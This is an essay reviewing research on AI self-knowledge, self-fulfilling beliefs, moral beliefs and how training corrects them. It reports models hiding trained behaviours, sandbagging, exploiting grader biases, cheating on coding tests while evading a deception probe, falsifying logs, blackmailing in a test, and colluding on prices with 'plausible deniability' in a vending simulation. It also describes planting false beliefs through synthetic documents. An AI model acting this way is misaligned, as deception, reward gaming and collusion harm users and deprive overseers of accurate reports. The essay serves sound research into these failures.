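### Training a model to predict itself

Developers can also score self-descriptions directly. In an early version of this, Binder and colleagues recorded a model's responses to many prompts, then trained it on about 30,000 questions about those responses, such as whether its answer to a number puzzle would be even or odd. The model had to answer at once, without first writing out its response to the prompt. On new sets of prompts, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

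A model might predict its own behaviour by learning general facts about it from the training examples. To check, the researchers trained a second model on the same facts about the first. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own responses correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model, predicted Llama's responses correctly only 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own responses correctly 49.4% of the time, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no questions about the model itself. Its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%. This is good evidence that the predictions drew on information inside the model.

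The ability was narrow. Trained models could not predict properties of long responses, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. They also had no advantage in predicting their own sycophancy. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Training did not consistently improve performance on most other tests of self-knowledge.

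Blandfort and Pawar repeated this training on four newer models and tested whether it improved the models' descriptions of how they tend to behave. The table shows each model's results before and after training.

| Model | Correct predictions about a single response | Correlation of self-description with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3 30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
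| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Accuracy therefore carried over to similar new prompts but hardly at all to general tendencies. The researchers also trained models to predict their own rates of behaviour, such as how many of 100 similar questions they would answer with "yes". The models got much better at this, but again did not improve broadly elsewhere. Blandfort and Pawar hypothesise that a model already computes its next response when it reads a prompt, so training only has to connect the report to that computation, whereas no single computation contains the model's rate of lying across a thousand situations.

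Other training methods reach further. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to state whether its answer would change if someone removed a hint from the question. The correct explanations came from the model's behaviour before training, which creates a problem, since training changes behaviour and makes the old explanations partly wrong. They added a penalty for such changes:

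loss = − average of log P(old explanation) + λ × (change in behaviour since the start)

The penalised model's behaviour still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model described its new behaviour in 79% of cases, although training had only rewarded explanations of the old. Without the penalty (λ = 0), behaviour changed more, and the model described its old behaviour better than its new behaviour. The penalised model also seemed to use some of the same internal activity for answering and for explaining. Across many places in the network, the effects of altering that activity on answers and on explanations had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty. When the researchers combined the explanation training with other training that changed the model's behaviour, its explanations changed to match, without new examples. These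 results suggest that developers can tie self-descriptions to behaviour fairly easily, at least for narrow questions that they know to ask.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models open questions about their own behaviour. They gave each of several hundred copies of Llama 3.3 70B a known peculiarity, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one small add-on for all the copies that made each describe its own peculiarity when asked. They tested the add-on on 56 other models from AuditBench, an existing benchmark in which each model has a hidden behaviour and has been trained not to admit it. With the add-on, 50 of the 56 described their behaviour correctly at least once. An automated investigator identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts with the add-on, against 53% with the next best tool. A model's weights can therefore contain usable information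 about behaviour that the model denies.

The add-on also produced false confessions. With it, models that did not deliberately underperform reported doing so in 15.8% of answers, compared with 33% for two models that did. Another model had learned dozens of habits to exploit its grader's biases. With the add-on it reported 16 of 52, up from 2, but it never stated the goal behind them.

Shenoy and colleagues cite *Tell me about yourself* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, as evidence that models have some privileged access to behaviours they have learned, and that this access improves with model size. But they describe current models' self-reports as often unreliable. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a simpler case in which researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to certain prompts with particular words. The model could then say what its first word would be, without having been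 trained on that question. But the test limited its answers to the 50 trained words, so merely associating each prompt with a word would produce the same result.

### Whether reports depend on internal states

A model's self-report may be correct without being based on its internal state. For example, a model might say that it is thinking about music because the conversation mentions a concert. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, found that ordinary training on self-reports leads models to rely on such correlated clues. When they altered the internal value being reported during training and rewarded reports of the altered value, the reports became more accurate, particularly on unfamiliar data.

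*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Claude models can report internal states without special training. Lindsey recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a pattern that roughly represents the concept of bread. He added this pattern to the model's activations in an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought.

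At the best injection strength and location, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials, before it had written anything that could give the answer away. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The same injections didn't make it answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward agreement cannot explain the result. Models with only pretraining reported injections no more often when one was present than when none was, which suggests that post-training helped bring out the ability.

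Injection could also give the model a false belief about itself. When researchers put an out-of-place word such as "bread" into Claude's answer, it normally said the word was a mistake. But when they also injected the concept of bread into its earlier activations, it accepted the word as intentional.

Lindsey's experiment shows that some reports depend on real internal states, but those states were brief and researchers created them artificially. A model could notice a thought about bread without knowing whether it would falsify a log. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged self-access mixed. It cites a study in which models' judgements of whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

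### Beliefs that make themselves true

A model rewarded for predicting its own behaviour can improve by changing either its beliefs or its behaviour. Suppose a model outputs the probability that its next answer will be honest, and training applies the Brier penalty from the section on confidence. If the model is honest 70% of the time and predicts 70%, its average penalty is still 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The penalty would be zero if the model were always honest and predicted 100%, or if it always lied and predicted 0%, so training rewards predictable behaviour whether or not it is honest.

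To address this problem, Binder and colleagues compared trained and untrained models on prompts where the answers varied equally, and the advantage from training remained. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's tests, however, training on self-prediction made three of four models behave more like other models, which made them easier to predict without self-knowledge.

With a self-fulfilling belief, the belief itself changes the behaviour. How much this matters depends on the strength of the influence. Suppose a model cuts corners at this rate:

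actual rate = 10% + ½ × expected rate

Suppose a model that expects to cut corners 60% of the time does so 40% of the time. If it learns from this and expects 40%, the rate falls to 30%, then to 25%, and eventually settles at 20%, the only expectation that comes true. Evidence corrects the belief in this case, even though the actual rate changes along with the belief. But if the actual rate always equals the expected rate, evidence will confirm any expectation, whether it is 5% or 60%.

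The cost of an error, as the first section defined it, has no clear meaning here, because the truth doesn't stay fixed while the belief changes. If someone changes the 5% model's belief to 60%, the new belief becomes true. For the same reason, we can't ask whether training would correct the belief if it were false.

Task reward can still favour one self-fulfilling belief over another. Suppose the coding agent from the first section expects to fail at long tasks and completes 10% of them, while another agent expects to succeed and completes 60%. Both are right about themselves, but the confident agent earns 0.5 points more per task, so training will favour confidence if the agent being trained sometimes persists. Reward may not favour either belief when the beliefs are about values, since an agent that expects to be honest with users can pass the same coding tests as one that expects to deceive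 them. If deception earns more, reward will favour the agent that expects to deceive.

### Stories about AI in the training text

The experiments by Tice and colleagues described in the first section suggest that models behave differently depending on what they read about AI systems. Ordinary web text seems to have this effect too, since misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31% when the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI before pretraining. Adding documents about well-behaved AIs worked better than filtering, even on questions the documents didn't cover, where misaligned choices fell from 40% to 6%.

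The effect of the good examples survived post-training, in which Tice and colleagues taught the models to follow instructions and produce answers that people prefer. After post-training, under a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model given good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The model given bad examples also ended up better behaved than the ordinary one, which should not happen if models simply did what they had read about. Perhaps reading about misconduct made it easier to identify and discourage in post-training.

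These were small models that answered two-option questions, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested a model about the size of its o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy on 230,000 of the same team's documents about well-behaved AIs, a second on the same number of the team's documents about badly behaved AIs, and a third on neither set. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training.

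On the questions from the original study, the copies still differed in the expected order, but by less. In more varied conversations, the two copies with added documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the copy without them. In tests of agents using tools, the three copies' averages did not differ significantly. Behaviour in most of the conversation tests improved during reinforcement learning, whatever documents the model had been trained on. OpenAI suggests that the documents may have had an effect because they drew attention to alignment, and that it may have mattered little whether the AIs in them behaved well.

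This is evidence against a strong self-fulfilling effect in capable models, but only for one kind of document. The 340 million tokens of added text may be too little. The documents could also have made the models better at recognising tests, which would hide a difference in how they behave elsewhere.

The results fit an objection from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios about advanced AI. Its essay *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, written before these experiments, argues that post-training influences a model's values far more than pretraining does. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, despite all the fiction about murderous robots. The group expects training on hard tasks to become more important and to teach models to value success and power, whatever they have read. It bases this partly on a forecast that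 reasoning training would reach half of all training compute by 2026, but admits that it has no formal argument linking a share of compute to a share of influence on values.

The essay also discusses a 2025 Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained one version of Claude on invented documents claiming that Claude constantly cheats for reward, and another on documents claiming that it never does. The first version then cheated more than the second. Later training that addressed its behaviour nearly eliminated the difference.

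A reader objected that models may fall back on characters from fiction in situations that post-training doesn't cover. On this view, post-training may make a model flatter its users, but the model learned from stories what else flatterers do. Scott Alexander, replying for the AI Futures Project, said this made sense but asked for examples. Another reader asked whether a model might scheme to protect goals from pretraining against later training. Alexander expected a model to learn to pursue goals during task training, which would mostly replace any goals it had acquired from text. OpenAI's tests of agents fit that expectation. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and coding didn't cover the tested situations either, and the documents still made no clear difference.

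Blackmail may be an exception. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional executive in a test, and Anthropic traced this to science fiction in the model's training text, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes more cautious wording, that the model "most likely" learned the behaviour there. In OpenAI's experiment, a blackmail test was the only conversation test where the good documents led to clearly better behaviour than the bad ones, and the only one where behaviour didn't improve during reinforcement learning. But even the copy trained on documents about badly behaved AIs did better on this test than the copy with no added documents, which a simple self-fulfilling effect can't explain.

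When later training overrides a model's expectation about itself, it may change only the behaviour and leave the expectation in place. A model could learn from documents that AI assistants never cheat, then learn to cheat on coding tasks because cheating raises its score. Its belief about itself would stop being self-fulfilling and become false, and no score would depend on it. Blandfort and Pawar's models, which understated their harmful behaviour, may have held a false belief of this kind, or they may have known the truth and given the answer that raters like.

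## Moral questions

A model could describe its own values accurately and still be wrong about whether they are good. Developers can check the description by watching what the model does, but they have no comparable way to check whether the model is right to believe, for example, that a doctor may lie to a dying patient to spare her distress.

### What people think, what developers want and what is right

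A model can be right or wrong about what people think of the doctor's lie, what its developer wants it to say about the lie, and whether the lie is actually morally permissible.

Pretraining rewards a model for accurately predicting what people think about moral questions. Suppose 60% of the writers who discuss the question say that the doctor may not lie, and 40% say that she may. A model that assigns those probabilities has an average prediction loss of 0.67 on the answer. Suppose also that the lie is wrong, and that a second model has worked this out and gives "she may not" a probability of 90%. Its average loss is higher, at 0.98. Pretraining therefore penalises a model for letting the moral truth influence its predictions.

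Training on human preferences rewards the kind of answers the developer wants. If the developer tells raters to prefer answers that present both sides, the model learns to present both sides. Raters make mistakes, but their scores still push the model in the direction the developer chose.

Nobody has a verified answer to whether the doctor may lie. Two models could disagree about this but agree about public opinion and the developer's wishes, and still write the same answers and earn the same score. The mistaken model's error is then score-neutral. If a moral belief does influence the model's answers, raters will push it toward their own opinion, which distorts the belief whenever they are wrong.

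Training can still correct some moral mistakes indirectly, because many of them depend on factual ones. A model that believes lobsters cannot feel pain may see nothing wrong with boiling them alive. If it learns from biology papers that they can, its moral judgement may change. But no score measures whether the step from "lobsters feel pain" to "so boiling them alive is wrong" is correct.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

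Philosophers have raised a similar problem about human morality, with natural selection in the place of training. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues against realism about value, the view that some truths about what is good, or about what we have reason to do, hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes. These attitudes include desires, feelings of approval and judgements about value. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

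1. Natural selection has greatly influenced which evaluative judgements people make.
2. According to realism, some evaluative truths do not depend on those judgements or on any other evaluative attitude.
3. Either the influence of selection was related to these truths or it was not.
4. If it was not, most of our evaluative judgements are probably false, unless they are true by an enormous coincidence.
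5. If it was, selection must have favoured our ancestors for grasping these truths, and this is a poor scientific explanation.
6. Realists must therefore accept scepticism, an enormous coincidence or a poor explanation, so we should give up realism.

In support of the first premise, Street points to judgements that people make in nearly every culture, such as the judgement that we owe more to our own children than to strangers. Creatures with the opposite tendency would have left few descendants. She thinks selection acted on unreflective tendencies that we share with other animals, and that these tendencies influenced our considered judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often have felt that a situation called for killing another man's children, and our moral theories would probably look different.

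Street compares a person whose values came from selection to someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. Street argues that thinking would not correct the course, because moral reflection tests some evaluative judgements against others. If the judgements we started with had no connection to the truth, the ones we use to correct them have none either.

The size of the coincidence depends on how many moral views are possible. Suppose there are ten independent moral questions, and the process that gave us our answers did not depend on the truth. If each question has two possible answers, we would get at least eight right about once in 18 tries. If each has ten possible answers, that falls to about once in 2.7 million tries. Street's argument requires something like the second case, and she thinks the range of possible values is huge. One could, for example, think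 that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it.

The fifth premise rests on comparing two explanations. According to the tracking account, parents who believed they should care for their children did better because the belief was true and grasping such truths helped them. According to Street's own explanation, the adaptive link account, they did better because the belief made them care for their children. Her explanation is simpler, since it works whether or not the belief is true. It also covers judgements that many people now reject, such as that outsiders deserve worse treatment. Noticing a fire helped our ancestors because it could burn them, but a moral truth of the kind most realists have in mind could not harm anyone who failed to notice it.

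Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to the tracking account are flawed and that realists can therefore resist the dilemma.

### The same argument about training

Street says that any cause of our evaluative judgements, not just evolution, raises her dilemma if it meets two conditions. First, it must have influenced so many of our judgements that we would have to become sceptics if its influence had nothing to do with the truth. Second, there must be a better scientific explanation of its influence than that it tracked the truth.

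Training satisfies the first condition at least as well as natural selection does. A model gets nearly all its moral judgements from its training text and the scores it receives. Raters read and score these judgements, so training can also act on them directly, whereas natural selection worked through inherited tendencies.

The second condition seems to hold too. A model's judgement that cruelty is wrong comes from training text in which most writers share that view, and from raters who prefer that answer. This explains the judgement whether or not cruelty is wrong. The analogy weakens if the people who wrote the text or chose the rewards have moral knowledge. The model could then inherit true beliefs from them, as a student can learn true things from a good textbook without being able to check them. Whether the model's moral beliefs are reliable would depend on whether human ones are, and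 Street's argument applies to those.

Training could easily produce the belief that an AI system owes more to its user than to anyone else. A model that acts on this belief helps its user and gets a high score, just as an animal that favours its young leaves more descendants. Training would reinforce the belief even if strangers mattered just as much as the user.

Some realists reply by assuming a moral claim, such as that survival is good. Selection made people value survival because those who valued it tended to stay alive. If survival is good, their belief is true, and this isn't a coincidence, even though selection didn't favour it for being true. A developer could similarly argue that helping people is good, and that a model rewarded for helping people will therefore come to hold a true belief. Street would object that the starting claim is itself one of the judgements in doubt. The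 reply still shows how training could give a model true moral beliefs if its developers started with the right assumptions, but if their assumptions were wrong, nothing in the training would reveal the error.

### Moral knowledge as a by-product of reasoning

Natural selection never rewarded anyone for doing astrophysics, but people can do it because the ability grew out of more general ones. Moral knowledge might have a similar origin. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012) offer a version of this idea in their reply to Street in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They defend the principle of universal benevolence, which says that one individual's good matters no more than anyone else's.

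Crisp (2025) sets out the argument in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. The ability to reason clearly helps creatures survive. If universal benevolence is a truth that reason alone can discover, like the truths of arithmetic, then we should expect rational beings to converge on it, even if believing it never helped anyone survive. Selection easily explains why people favour themselves and their families, which gives us less reason to trust that tendency, but it doesn't explain why anyone would believe in complete impartiality.

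Street had already considered the suggestion that moral knowledge is a by-product of some other capacity. She thinks that grasping moral truths would take a specialised ability, which is no more likely to arise by accident than an eye. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that grasping them takes only ordinary reason. The disagreement then depends on whether ordinary reason can grasp moral truths as it grasps those of arithmetic.

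*Evolution and Impartiality* (Kahane, 2014) raises a different objection. Universal benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. That takes further beliefs, such as that suffering is bad, and selection explains this belief better than it explains almost any other, since animals that enjoyed injury would have left few offspring. If an evolutionary explanation undermines our partiality toward our families, it should also undermine our belief that suffering is bad, and then the principle has nothing to apply to. De Lazari-Radek and Singer respond that if such explanations threaten every theory of well-being equally, they give us no reason to prefer one theory to another. Kahane thinks this misses the point. Cult members who learn that they admire their leader only because someone brainwashed them should stop admiring him, not resume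 arguing about why he is great.

Crisp has doubts about the claim of convergence. De Lazari-Radek and Singer appeal to thinkers from several religious traditions, but the benevolence these traditions teach mostly depends on social roles and reciprocity. He does find a weaker principle undeniable, namely that we have some reason to produce more happiness rather than less when everything else is equal.

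If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, a model could become more accurate about morality by training on mathematics and programming, even if no score depended on its moral beliefs. This extends to morality the view that shared reasoning spreads accuracy everywhere. The extended view predicts that models will increasingly favour impartiality as they become more capable, whatever their raters prefer. Agreement among today's models would be weak evidence for this, because they learn from much the same text.

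But the comparison with arithmetic supports the theory more than it supports models' moral reasoning. A model reasons well about numbers partly because training has marked millions of its calculations as right or wrong, and it could apply the same skill to moral premises that nothing has tested. Kahane's objection suggests that even a model that reasoned its way to impartiality would have to take its premises about what is good for people from its training text and raters.

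De Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that we should put least trust in the moral beliefs that reward would have produced whether or not they were true, such as a model's belief that its user matters most. A model's belief that it should sometimes disappoint its user for a stranger's sake would deserve more trust, provided the model hadn't learned it from a rater or document.

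### If moral truth depends on attitudes

Street's own solution is antirealism, on which evaluative truth depends on our attitudes. In one version, a judgement about what someone has reason to do is true if that person would hold it in reflective equilibrium, after testing all their evaluative judgements against one another. Selection helped give us our attitudes, and those attitudes determine which evaluative judgements are true for us, so we should expect our attitudes to agree with the evaluative truth. People can still make mistakes, since someone who thinks that outsiders deserve worse treatment is wrong if that judgement conflicts with the rest of what they value.

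The implications for a trained system depend on whose attitudes count. If the model's own attitudes count, assuming it has any, then training cannot have led its values as a whole away from the truth, because training supplied the standard of truth. Its only moral errors are conflicts among its own values and mistakes about the facts. But a model that consistently valued deception would make no moral mistake by deceiving people. Its developers would still want to retrain it, but they couldn't say that it had missed a moral truth. Street notes that two communities whose attitudes fix different meanings for the word "good" would talk past each other, and a model and its developer might do the same.

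If moral truth depends on human attitudes, it is a fact about what people would judge after thinking everything through. Learning to predict text then gives a model some useful training, since the text contains many arguments and accounts of people changing their minds. But the model is scored on how well it predicts what people actually wrote. A model trained only on text from 1700 would learn that many writers accepted slavery. It would not predict that text any better by working out that those writers' own values, followed consistently, condemned slavery. A model trained on today's text has the same problem with whatever conclusions people haven't reached yet.

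### Philosophy without an answer key

The computer scientist Wei Dai has raised a broader worry, the argument from philosophical difficulty. Advanced AI will make many philosophical questions urgent, including moral ones, and nobody knows how to train a system to answer them well. A program can check a proof, and a chess game has a winner, but in philosophy the best available score is usually someone's opinion of the argument. Training may therefore produce arguments that persuade the grader whether or not they are sound. Meanwhile, the same systems will improve quickly at engineering, where feedback is plentiful.

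If developers hired good philosophers as graders, the model could learn what those philosophers approve of, but they disagree with one another. Crisp writes that agreement on the main theories of ethics looks as distant as it did a century ago, and he thinks philosophers should suspend judgement when equally competent people disagree with them. Suppose that 40% of the graders favour one theory, 35% a second and 25% a third. A model that gets a point whenever its grader agrees will do best by always defending the first theory, although most of the graders favour another.

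Developers could instead reward the parts of philosophy they can check. A grader can often tell whether a conclusion follows from its premises, whether an answer contradicts an earlier one, and whether a factual claim is true. This should make a model better at detecting bad arguments. But many incompatible moral theories are consistent with themselves and with the facts, so an egoist and a utilitarian, for example, could both pass these checks.

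A more hopeful reply is that humans had no training signal for philosophy either, yet they seem to have made moral progress, for example by rejecting slavery. If general reasoning and argument were enough for people, they may be enough for a model that has learned to reason. However, we call the change progress because we now hold the later view. Street would accept that it was progress by our own values but deny that it shows people coming closer to an independent truth.

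Finally, a model could leave the hardest moral questions to people, or at least say how unsure it is. This would reduce the damage from a false moral belief. But developers have no direct way to train such caution to the right level, because the Brier penalty that improved models' stated confidence on factual questions works only if developers know whether each answer was right.

### Values and surface features

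Experiments cannot show whether a model's moral beliefs are true, but they can test what it learns from examples of people's choices, which preference training relies on. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen et al., 2025) tests whether models learn a person's values from such choices or only the surface features that happen to accompany those values.

In their example, a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and these doctors all happen to be family physicians. An assistant that learns the value will recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that learns the surface feature will recommend any family physician.

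The benchmark works in three steps:

1. The model reads about choices in which a value and a surface feature always go together. For example, a user repeatedly prefers an AI system that avoids harm and writes formally over one that promotes justice and writes informally.
2. The model then sees a new pair of options with the features swapped, so that the system that avoids harm writes informally and the system that promotes justice writes formally.
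3. The model predicts which one the user will choose.

The values came from two established lists, W. D. Ross's moral duties and Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The surface features were 20 pairs that human raters had judged mostly matters of taste. Across nine models, the predictions followed the value 30% of the time. Every model scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the value helped somewhat, but they stayed below 50%.

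The examples themselves give no reason to favour either explanation, because both predict every choice equally well. In terms of Bayes' rule:

odds of value over feature, after the examples = odds before the examples × 1

The models' answers therefore reflect an assumption that predates the examples, apparently that people care more about style than about values. This isn't clearly a mistake, since a user who always picks formal language may really care about it.

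These results don't show a change in moral belief, since the examples were in the prompt and the models' parameters stayed the same. They also concern what a particular user wants, not what is right. But preference training has the same weakness. If the honest answers in the training data are also the polite ones, a model that has learned to be polite will score the same as one that has learned to value honesty. The two would differ only in situations where honesty is rude, and if training never includes those situations, it can't correct the model that learned politeness instead.

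### When cheating stops looking like deception

Reinforcement learning changes a model's parameters, so it could change a moral belief itself. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, looked for something close to this in *The Obfuscation Atlas* (2026). Its researchers trained models on programming tasks in which a model could earn reward by writing the expected test answers directly into its program. They monitored the models with a probe that detects deception from activations. During training, some models came to cheat without triggering the probe, even when training didn't penalise them for triggering it.

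On one interpretation, the models stopped representing this kind of cheating as deceptive. Reward would then have helped change a morally significant belief. But training may instead have altered the models' activations so much that the old probe no longer worked on them. This second explanation would be more likely if a new probe, trained on the altered activations, could still separate cheating from honest work. Even on the first interpretation, the models' belief about whether an action is deceptive would have changed, which is different from coming to represent deception as acceptable.

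Training on Jose and Stastny's documents in favour of reward hacking changed one of the model's moral views more clearly. But those documents were written to teach that view, so this is evidence that training can change what a model says is right, not that task reward does.

### Price-fixing in a simulated business

A model can also break a moral rule without giving it up. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes this in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. In the Vending-Bench simulation, a model runs a vending-machine business and tries to make money, and in one version several models compete. In one run, Fable 5 ruled out fixing prices with its competitors, writing "that's unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in that run, it considered proposing a price agreement to a competitor and noted that this could pass as "market stabilization" with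 "plausible deniability". Anthropic cites Fable 5's price-fixing as an earlier and milder case of the biased reasoning it found in Mythos 5.

In five runs against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted its proposals, and GPT-5.5 never did. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a difference this large would appear about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many messages to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to collude. But the share of its messages that tried to coordinate with competitors was more than twice that of Opus 4.8.

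These runs are evidence of inconsistency between what a model says and what it does. They don't show that Fable 5 changed its mind about price-fixing, since it continued to describe some of its own plans as "technically collusion". Often it changed its description of the act instead. If an agreement counts as market stabilisation, the rule against price-fixing doesn't apply to it, so the model can make the agreement and keep the rule. Mythos 5's claim that its targets were simulated could likewise have made a rule against harming strangers seem irrelevant.

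The simulation also complicates the moral judgement. Fable 5 wrote that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation, and it was right that no real customer would lose money. A person can collude in a board game without changing their view of real cartels. But the simulation doesn't explain why Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud there, even when the testers tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that the model avoids the kinds of misconduct that are easiest to detect. It may instead have learned a firm rule against fraud from many clear examples and a weaker one against price-fixing.

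Claude Opus 5, a later model, behaved similarly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that it recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, an American competition law, but later proposed that competitors divide up products or set minimum prices. It also broke 11 truces with competitors across all runs, compared with two for a GPT model and one for a Kimi model.

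Training could produce this pattern by scoring moral answers and business results separately, as with the coding agent that edits tests and denies doing so. A model that states the rule correctly and then finds a reason it doesn't apply can score well on both. This is a hypothesis, because Andon Labs tested finished models, and nobody has reported how often the models' training rewarded collusion or anything like it.

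## How to find out which beliefs training corrects

Someone with access to the training tasks could count how often collusion earned reward. The same kind of count works for any belief a developer can state precisely. It takes the least work of six methods for finding out which beliefs training corrects.

### Count the tasks that depend on the belief

Chauhan and colleagues describe three conditions that a task must meet before it can directly correct a false belief. A developer can check a sample of training tasks against them:

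1. The false belief leads to a different answer from the true one.
2. The answer key contradicts the false belief.
3. The model sometimes gives the answer in the key, so that training has something to reinforce.

A program can sometimes check the first condition. For the false belief about rounding in Python, the researchers ran each task's program normally and then again with a rounding function that worked as the model expected. If the output changed, the task depended on the belief.

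Few tasks may meet all three conditions. In the run described in the first section, the key for "the *k*-th smallest" was usually right, but the model solved so few of those tasks that only one entered the first round of training.

These counts show whether training can correct a belief directly, but not how fast. Four runs trained against the misreading of "at most *n*". The run that made the most progress in three rounds began with only nine usable tasks, while the others began with 17 to 31.

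Rare tasks are also easy to miss. If a sample of 3,000 tasks contains none that depends on a belief, the true share could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a training run of a million tasks would contain about 1,000 of them.

A shortcut for selecting tasks can fail without warning. Chauhan and colleagues wanted tasks in which the limit *n* did not appear in the list, so they selected tasks where the answer key was the same with or without the misreading. This rule selected hundreds of tasks, but when the researchers read the inputs, every list they could check contained the limit. In some tasks, the model had written a definition that made the misreading correct, such as "the cap value itself does not count".

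### Change the belief and measure the score

A more direct method is to give an agent the true belief, then the false one, and compare its scores on the same tasks. The difference estimates how much the error lowers the score, as defined in the first section.

The comparison is easiest when an agent keeps its beliefs in written notes. In *Is this machine playing?*, researchers deleted every mention of a claim from an agent's notes, then ran the edited and unedited agents five times on each of four tasks. One agent had discovered that throwing a rock hard enough creates new blocks. Without that claim in its notes, it built two towers on average instead of six, and its other scores stayed the same. Another agent had learned to throw blocks in mid-jump. Without that claim, it took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to land a block on a peak, but in a different task it got more objects onto the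 same peak, probably because it went back to placing them. A true belief can therefore lower the score on some tasks, and how much an error lowers the overall score depends on the mix of tasks in training.

Small effects on the score are hard to measure this way. If the coding agent from the first section passes about half its tasks, a developer would need about 6,300 attempts with each belief to have an 80% chance of detecting that its mistake about sorting lowers its average score by 0.025. For its mistake about the calendar date, the number is about 4 trillion. A developer who finds no difference therefore can't tell whether an error is score-neutral or untested. It is better to measure the drop in score only on tasks that depend on the belief, then multiply by how often such tasks occur in training.

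When the belief is in the model's parameters, the developer can state the opposite in the prompt or train the model on synthetic documents. Models easily give up claims made in the prompt, and training on documents requires a separate run for each claim. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* offers a compromise, in which one training run on many facts makes the model treat new facts in its prompt more like things it already knows. The effect was still growing as the researchers added more facts.

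Training on documents can also have side effects. Jose and Stastny found that their documents in favour of reward hacking increased misalignment on one of three tests before any reinforcement learning. A fair comparison is therefore between two copies of the model trained on opposite claims, as in the experiments on beliefs about graders.

The developer should repeat the measurement during training, because a belief's effect on behavior can grow. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, beliefs about the grader had little effect on whether an early version of o3 falsified a log, but a large effect on whether a late version did.

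### Plant false beliefs in several domains and resume training

None of the planting experiments described earlier fully tests whether a planted belief fades only when it lowers the score, so the following is a proposal with invented numbers.

The researchers choose 12 false claims in each of three domains: an obscure programming library, cooking, and the model's own circumstances. One claim in the last domain is that an automatic filter reads the agent's logs. They also choose 12 true claims that the model doesn't know. The experiment then has four steps:

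1. Plant all 48 claims in one model with synthetic documents, adjusting the number of documents until the model gives each planted answer in about 90% of samples.
2. Make two copies of the model and train both on the same tasks. Every false claim comes up equally often, with equally strong evidence against it.
3. In one copy, let the score depend on a randomly chosen half of the false claims. In the other copy, let it depend on the other half.
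4. At intervals, ask questions that look unlike the training tasks, and record how often each copy gives the planted answer, the correct answer and any other answer.

For example, a task might ask the agent to fix a program and leave a note for whoever reads the logs. One file contains a comment by the engineer who reads the logs. In the copy where this claim affects the score, the agent earns the point only if the engineer could use the note, while in the other copy the point depends only on the program.

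Both copies start with the same beliefs and see the same evidence, so a difference between them on the same claim must come from scoring or from chance. Comparing domains also requires beliefs that are equally strong in each. Slocum and colleagues found that planting a belief works better when the documents agree and state the claim directly, so the documents should be equally consistent and direct in every domain. The researchers should also match the claims on several measures of belief. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), for example, averages three measures into one score.

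The beliefs should not start out too strong. A model that gives the correct answer in 10% of samples has a 57% chance of giving it at least once in eight attempts. At 1%, the chance falls to 8%, and training would have little to reinforce.

The experiment needs several pairs of copies because results vary between training runs. Two of Chauhan and colleagues' runs started from the same planted model but reached 28% and 58% correct readings. If the gap between scored and unscored claims has a standard deviation of 20 points across pairs, eight pairs would be enough to estimate the average gap to within about 17 points. That would distinguish a gap of 50 points from none, although estimates for single domains would be less precise.

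The table shows how often the model might still give the planted answer after training, under four hypotheses.

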